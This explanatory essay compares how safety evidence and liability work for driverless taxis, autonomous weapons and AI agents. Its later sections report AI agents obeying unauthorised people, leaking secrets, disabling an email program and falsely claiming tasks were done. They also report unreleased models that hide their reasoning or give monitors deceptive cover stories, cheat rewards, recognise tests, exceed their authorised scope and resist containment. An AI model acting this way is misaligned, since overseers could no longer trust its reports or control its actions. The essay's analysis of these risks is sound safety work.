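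The first part of the Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), also lets the government issue a "redress notice" when a self-driving vehicle has committed a traffic infraction that caused road users loss, inconvenience or annoyance. These notices could cover some of the blocked junctions that don't appear in crash statistics.

Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first significant operational parts have taken effect and provide a legal basis for driverless taxi and bus services. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

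### The Tesla verdict in Florida

In the United States, a dispute about who should pay can last for years. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

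In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending, more than seven years after the crash.

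The case concerned driver assistance, so McGee still had to watch the road, and the jury held him mainly responsible. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would divide responsibility for a robotaxi crash. It does show that a manufacturer can owe a large sum even when someone else was more at fault.

Most of the award is punitive damages, which have drawn particular criticism. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them, and points out that the driver was primarily responsible. The second point is weaker than the first, because a company with a smaller share of the responsibility may still have behaved very badly. But the foundation is right that punitive damages need a different justification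 from compensation, since Angulo's injuries are equally severe whether Tesla was reckless or merely mistaken.

Other critics want the appeals court to reject the whole verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) says the verdict would wrongly give manufacturers a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse it. If the court doesn't, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

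### Should companies share the bill?

Families for Safe Streets, the group that proposed the tenfold safety rule, wants to spare victims this kind of wait. Streetsblog USA describes the group's plan for a fund that would automatically pay victims up to a set amount without proof of fault. Carmakers, parts manufacturers, software providers, fleet operators and ride-hailing platforms would all contribute according to their market share. Victims could claim more than the set amount, but the companies could dispute the extra. The companies would divide the costs among the responsible parties after the victim had received a first payment. The group says this would move the risk of a crash from victims to the industry that profits from the cars.

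If the set amount were at least $300,000, the pedestrian with the broken hip would get all her money quickly. If it were $100,000, she could pay some of her bills at once but might have to fight for the other $200,000.

Andrew Miller, who contributed to the framework, supports quick payment without proof of fault but objects to the shared fund. In Changing Lanes, he argues that the safest companies would subsidise the most dangerous ones. Suppose two companies each have half the market. One injures ten people a year and the other 50, and each injury costs the fund $200,000. The fund pays out $12 million, so each company contributes $6 million, and $4 million of the safer company's contribution covers the other's crashes.

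The fund would also weaken the incentive to improve. If the more dangerous company prevents one injury, the fund saves $200,000, but the company's own contribution falls by only $100,000. It would therefore lose money by spending $150,000 to prevent that injury, even though the improvement is worth more than it costs. With ten companies of equal size, each would keep only a tenth of the saving.

The fund's supporters can reply that contributions should reflect each company's risk and claims history, as the framework suggests, although Miller thinks it gives too little detail on this to answer his objection. They can also point to the plan to divide costs after the victim is paid, under which a dangerous company might have to repay the fund for its crashes. But if "responsible" means "at fault", nobody would repay the cost of a crash caused by a skid on ice or by a defect that careful testing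 had missed. Safer companies would still subsidise those crashes, whose victims most need a fund that pays regardless of fault.

Miller also disputes the comparison with aviation, where each airline is liable for its own accidents and must carry insurance. He thinks the American nuclear industry is a closer model, because it has a compulsory pool that pays victims first and allocates fault later. Congress set up the pool because no single operator could afford the worst accidents. But nuclear operators are few, similar and heavily inspected, whereas some driverless-car companies are much more dangerous than others.

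Still, one faulty update to a whole fleet could bankrupt a small company. That is a good reason to have a pool, but only for claims that a company and its insurer can't meet. Each company, or its insurer, should pay at once for the injuries its cars cause, whether or not anyone was at fault, and then recover money from any suppliers that were responsible. The pedestrian would be no worse off than under the full fund, since she knows whose taxi hit her and wouldn't have to find out which part failed.

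Britain seems to be moving towards an arrangement like this. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that self-driving entities and operators will need business insurance as well as motor insurance, with the Motor Insurers' Bureau as insurer of last resort. The EU directive similarly allows member states to compensate victims through a separate scheme if the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

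Totaro and Raso propose a different kind of fund, partly to protect companies from lawsuits that might discourage them from developing driverless cars. Congress would create the fund so that victims could bypass the courts. It did the same after the September 11 attacks, when people who accepted money from a federal fund gave up their right to sue. Companies that took part might contribute according to how far their cars drove. The fund would cover good-faith design decisions and unforeseen events, but exclude companies that committed fraud or deliberately broke safety rules. Totaro and Raso leave many details open, including how much to pay for pain and suffering and whether a victim's own carelessness should matter.

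Contributions based only on mileage would create the same subsidy that worries Miller. This fund would also take more away from victims if they had to give up their right to sue, because a lawsuit can force a company to reveal what it knew. Totaro and Raso accept that courts would have fewer chances to define reasonable care, but criminal and civil investigations could continue. That may not be enough for a pedestrian who wants to know why the taxi hit her, since investigators may never look into a crash whose only injury was a broken hip. She should therefore be able to get the recordings and an explanation as well as the money, without having to sue.

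## What changes when the system is a weapon or a general-purpose AI agent?

The case for driverless taxis depends on four features of driving that other activities may lack. Police and insurers already record many human crashes, so regulators have a human benchmark. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure to risk. Minor crashes and near misses are much more common than deaths, so engineers can find many faults before they kill anyone. A company can also restrict its cars to approved streets and weather.

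Neither autonomous weapons nor general-purpose AI agents have all four. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by running code, sending email and using websites. A general-purpose agent will attempt almost anything its user asks.

| | Driverless taxi | Autonomous weapon | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | Police and insurance records | Few public records of soldiers' mistakes | Possible for some jobs, but not for everything an agent might do |
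| Count of exposure | Miles | Attacks, but not the occasions when a soldier held fire | Tasks, which range from fixing a typo to running a company's computers |
| Small failures to learn from | Many, and mostly visible | Often secret | Many, but the agent may report success |
| Bounded operating domain | Approved streets and weather | Possible in some places, such as closed airspace | Only if someone restricts what the agent can reach |

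### Testing a weapon against people who adapt

An army might claim that its autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians than its soldiers do, as Ronald Arkin hoped armies could one day. To check this, an investigator would need to know how often soldiers in similar situations kill civilians by mistake. This rate is harder to calculate than a driver's crash rate per mile, because it must include every occasion when a soldier could have fired and did not, and nobody has a way to count those occasions.

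Counting attacks instead can be very misleading. Suppose a drone attacks every vehicle it classifies as military, and it correctly classifies 95% of military vehicles but mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a front line where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it attacks 855 military vehicles and one civilian one. In a town where only 10 of every 1,000 are military, it attacks about ten of each. The drone is equally accurate in both places, but the share of its attacks that hit civilians rises from about 0.1% on the front line to about 50% in the town.

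The enemy will also study the weapon and change their behaviour once they know what it targets, whereas fog doesn't change in response to a self-driving taxi. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that a machine cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, so its designers have to give it physical stand-ins for them. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and are not close to anyone else. An enemy who knows the rule can change uniforms or stay near civilians. Both responses make the weapon's test results less relevant, and staying near civilians also puts those civilians in more danger.

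Even with complete records, investigators would often disagree about which attacks were mistakes. Miller contrasts war with chess, in which both players know the board, the pieces and the rules. The laws of war require harm to civilians to be proportionate to the military advantage, and he points out that what counts as proportionate depends partly on the battle's stakes. He writes that in Gaza the Israeli army seems to have used AI targeting systems under an extremely permissive reading of this rule, putting tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target. A weapon that complied perfectly with such a permissive reading could still kill far too many people.

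The public evidence about such weapons consists mostly of isolated incidents. Miller cites a UN report that a drone tracked and attacked members of the Libyan National Army in 2020 without human intervention. He also notes that Ukraine, short of soldiers and conventional fighter aircraft, has come to rely heavily on semi-autonomous drones. Neither example gives outsiders data comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

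Even a well-known strike can remain unexplained for months. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly supported human decisions, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and its cause is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

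A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. At that pace, human approval is a weak safeguard unless many people share the checking. A faster system might also hit more wrong targets, even with a lower error rate. If slower planning allows 100 strikes a day and 5% hit the wrong target, that is five mistakes, while a faster system that allows 1,000 strikes with a 1% error rate would make ten.

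The people a weapon puts at risk usually have no say in whether it is deployed. A resident of Austin who thinks driverless taxis are dangerous can complain to officials, sue the company or vote. Villagers living under another country's drones have none of these options against the government that sent the drones. To justify the weapon to the villagers, that government would have to show that the weapon lowers their risk, but the government holds the evidence and isn't accountable to them.

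A restricted operating domain can make up for some of this. Miller thinks an unpredictable weapon is easier to accept if it cannot learn during a mission, has a short range and a small payload, and operates somewhere like trenches that civilians left long ago. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając gives the example of air combat, where the crew of a modern fighter can surrender only by bailing out, so every enemy aircraft in a closed zone is a legitimate target. In places like these, a mistake is unlikely to hit a civilian even if nobody knows the weapon's exact error rate.

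But armies have to fight where the enemy is, and commanders will be tempted to use a weapon over towns if it works well over trenches. Zając also expects that if many designs fail realistic tests, manufacturers and armed forces may press for easier ones. Taxi companies may do the same, but weapons manufacturers and armed forces can also argue that a delay will lose a war.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

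If the government that deploys a weapon is not accountable to the people it endangers, international rules have to serve some of the functions of a regulator. On November 21, 2026, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting such rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will write an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only after that whether it should be legally binding.

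The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort to secure a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately, and again called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

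Russia is right that the laws of war apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. But as most governments at the conference pointed out, those laws were written for human decisions. The general duty to spare civilians does not specify how an army should test a drone or who should see the results. A new instrument could do more good by addressing these practical matters than by restating the duty. For example, it could require tests against an opponent who tries to fool the weapon, limits on where and for how long it may operate, and a record of each attack for investigators. Even a non-binding text could give governments a common way to count mistakes, though those with the worst records would have the least reason to use it.

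### Why passing tests proves less for an AI agent

Nobody can list everything that people will ask of an AI agent, whose tasks are less predictable than those of a self-driving taxi. The same agent might book a flight and then reorganise a hospital's database. A failure rate per task would count both equally, so an agent could have a very low average failure rate and still be much too dangerous to use on the database.

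Kroll and colleagues object more generally to treating a model's test scores as evidence that a whole system is safe. Good scores are necessary, but accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. They cite a healthcare model that used patients' past care costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States cost less to treat than other patients with equivalent conditions, because of inequalities in care, so the model underestimated their needs. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed this.

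In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave each agent its own virtual machine, persistent memory and unrestricted power to run commands, and encouraged the agents to open email accounts. For two weeks, 20 researchers gave the agents tasks and tried to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its entire email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

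In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. Such false reports seriously hinder learning from small failures. A taxi that clips a kerb leaves a mark and a sensor log, but a user may never discover that an agent failed to delete a confidential file.

Shapira and colleagues also found that agents resisted some attacks, such as requests for help faking emails. Their agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when the researchers told them to, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Since the researchers were trying to cause failures, their results show which failures can happen but not how often ordinary users would encounter them. The agents also could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it back to a person, whereas a self-driving taxi must be able to recognise the edge of its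 operating domain to get a permit in California.

The agents could edit their own operating instructions, so after two weeks of use an agent might not behave like the version that passed the tests. Unlike a taxi company, which knows when it has changed its software, the agent's operator might not know that anything had changed.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, help to explain why old safeguards may not work for AI agents. They compare traditional tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems with agents that do the same work. A traditional tool might be risky in one respect but limited in others. For example, scanning a power plant's network can do catastrophic damage, but few people have access to the plant. With an agent, people cannot fully predict what it will do, how much damage it could cause, or how many people will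 use it and how skilled they will be. Happe and colleagues argue that a limit on one of these can make up for uncertainty about another, but not if all three are uncertain. They write only about security tools, but much the same is true of any agent with internet access that a company sells to the public.

A single test score can also hide how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each score 97% on a test that asks 1,000 questions once each. The first always fails the same 30 questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing any question each time. If testers ask every question ten times, the first model answers 97% of them correctly all ten times, but the second does so for only about 74%.

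An agent that performs hundreds of steps a day has many chances to make an error, and one wrong step can spoil the rest of the task. If each step had a 3% chance of going wrong, the agent would complete only about 54% of 20-step tasks without an error.

### Shared flaws and tests that a model can recognise

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, as every taxi in a fleet does, but one model can have far more users than any taxi company has cars. Suppose a million people each have an agent, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of deleting its owner's files this year. About 10,000 people will lose their files. Now suppose instead there is a 1% chance that all the agents share a flaw that will delete everyone's files on the same day. The expected loss is still 10,000 people's files. In a year-long trial with 1,000 agents, about ten participants would lose their files in the first case,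 and the company would know the risk. In the second case, the company would probably find nothing.

One advantage of sharing is that a company running the model on its own computers can fix every copy at once. It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with suitable hardware can then keep running the old version.

A more unusual problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Developers have long relied on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that some of the most advanced unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI hide their reasoning entirely or produce a deceptive "cover story" for human monitors. Training may make this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded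 for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, for example by getting around a safety restriction.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, good test results can be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is safe, and thinks that an unsafe one would misbehave in 1% of tasks. If the model then completes 500 test tasks without misbehaving, the assessor can be 99.9% confident. But if an unsafe model would recognise 99% of the tests and behave well in those, it would misbehave in only one test in 10,000. The same 500 results would then raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to just 90.4%. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help. The assessor would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as a way to read its internal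 activity.

### When OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

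A company that improves its autonomous taxis usually makes them safer, because driving better and driving more safely are nearly the same thing. An AI agent, however, can become better at its work and worse at respecting its limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had previously called that model state of the art at software engineering, cybersecurity and science.

The reported comparison was with the previous model, not with people, which is understandable because nobody knows how often human assistants exceed their instructions or misreport what they have done. But being no worse than the last version is a weak standard if that version was not safe enough. A company could meet this standard with every release without ever showing that any of its models was safe.

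The decision seems to have done customers little harm. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a new version. That is a much smaller harm than the deaths in RAND's comparison of early and late driverless cars, where the delay lasted 20 years.

Some employees think later models may never be ready. The sources who spoke to Mills say Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

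OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

These employees may not be representative, because people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, they have seen far more of the evidence than any outsider. Because of their warnings, the executives will not be able to claim that the danger was unforeseeable if one of these models does serious damage after its release.

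### Is internal use a kind of deployment?

Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, which some see as a solution to these worries. Outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics without direct access to the model.

Suppose the taxi company decided that its newest car was too dangerous for the public, but used it to drive employees across the city. Carrying employees would not make the car any safer for cyclists. Its failures could still harm people outside the test programme, so the company would have deployed it.

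The same reasoning applies to AI. A model that only proves theorems can do little harm to outsiders. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an error in that proof would have embarrassed the company without injuring anyone. An agent that writes the company's software or has access to the internet can harm outsiders. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was outside the test programme, regardless of what the developer called the activity.

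Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to accept responsibility for internal use of their models. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility starts in training. Ray notes that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that model development should be safe both inside the company and when models ship to users.

Keeping a model internal reduces some risks. Strangers can't ask it to help with a cyberattack, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers. But outsiders lose the chance to discover the model's faults, and may not know it exists. The company gets most of the benefit while other people bear part of the risk. A company should therefore need a safety case before it gives an agent access to anything through which the agent could harm outsiders, whether or not it plans to sell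 the agent.

### Outside auditors

A safety case for internal use would still leave the company judging itself unless an outsider could examine it. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

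This could be a real improvement, especially if the auditors can examine unreleased models and the records of what agents have done inside the companies. They could compare an agent's reports with the state of the computers it used, as Shapira and colleagues did. They could also ask staff privately whether managers had ignored a warning.

But the companies will hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor can describe a company's controls but has no agreed basis for judging them inadequate. The commitments are also voluntary. A taxi company in California has to convince a public authority that can refuse it a permit, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has no such power. A model that recognises the company's tests may also recognise the auditor's.

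### Harm that nobody can undo

Koopman's warnings about rare crashes apply even more strongly to disasters that could happen only once. A taxi company that misjudges the safety of its autonomous cars can stop the service after a few crashes. If an AI agent helps someone release a deadly virus, or an autonomous weapon starts a nuclear exchange, shutting the system down afterwards will not help. Engineers also can't learn the rate of such disasters from experience, because they would need several disasters to estimate it.

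Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. One release might seem acceptable if the model brought large benefits. After 50 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 40%. A developer that assesses each release separately could approve all 50 without considering their combined risk.

Delaying a release often only postpones its benefits. The benefit in the threshold formula is therefore what people gain from having the model now instead of later. If two months of earlier access is worth 1 unit and a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm, the company needs to be 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Tests can't justify that much confidence if the model might recognise them as tests.

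There are several good objections to such a strict standard. People may die because of a delay if a model would speed up medical research or find flaws in software before criminals do. Happe and colleagues note that Anthropic reported finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then limited public access to it. Repairing those flaws protects even people who never use AI. Zając similarly argues that Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea would take a serious risk by giving up a military advantage, and losing a war may be as irreversible as any harm a weapon does by mistake.

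Withholding a model may also achieve less than it seems to. Happe and colleagues cite research suggesting that small models can now compete with the largest ones at breaking into computer systems. They also describe a ransomware attack in July 2026 as the first documented case carried out entirely by a language model. If others will soon have the same ability, withholding a model mostly gives defenders more time to prepare, which helps only if they use it.

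Kroll and colleagues object to the focus on catastrophic risk from AI because they think speculation about future systems distracts from the ordinary failures of organisations. They are right about those failures, which would also make a catastrophe more likely. But if Mills's sources are right about what models already do in internal tests, we can worry about loss of control without speculating about future systems.

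A company can often reduce the harm instead of proving that it won't happen, which is the best reason not to require near certainty in every case. In the example, if better safeguards limited a dangerous model to 10 units of harm before someone stopped it and repaired the damage, the company would need to be about 91% sure, not 99.9%. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send needs much less evidence of safety than one that can send them itself, and an agent working on a backed-up copy of a database needs less than one working on the only copy. Limiting access to a few approved users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is the closest equivalent to starting with thirty taxis in daylight.

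A developer who publishes a powerful model's weights gives up the ability to restrict or withdraw it, as does anyone who deploys a weapon that nobody can recall. Miller thinks autonomous weapons with nuclear warheads should surely be prohibited, though he would accept some autonomous weapons under human supervision. The case for this prohibition doesn't depend on any estimate of how often the weapons would fail, because even a very good estimate could be wrong, and nobody would get a second chance to correct the mistake.
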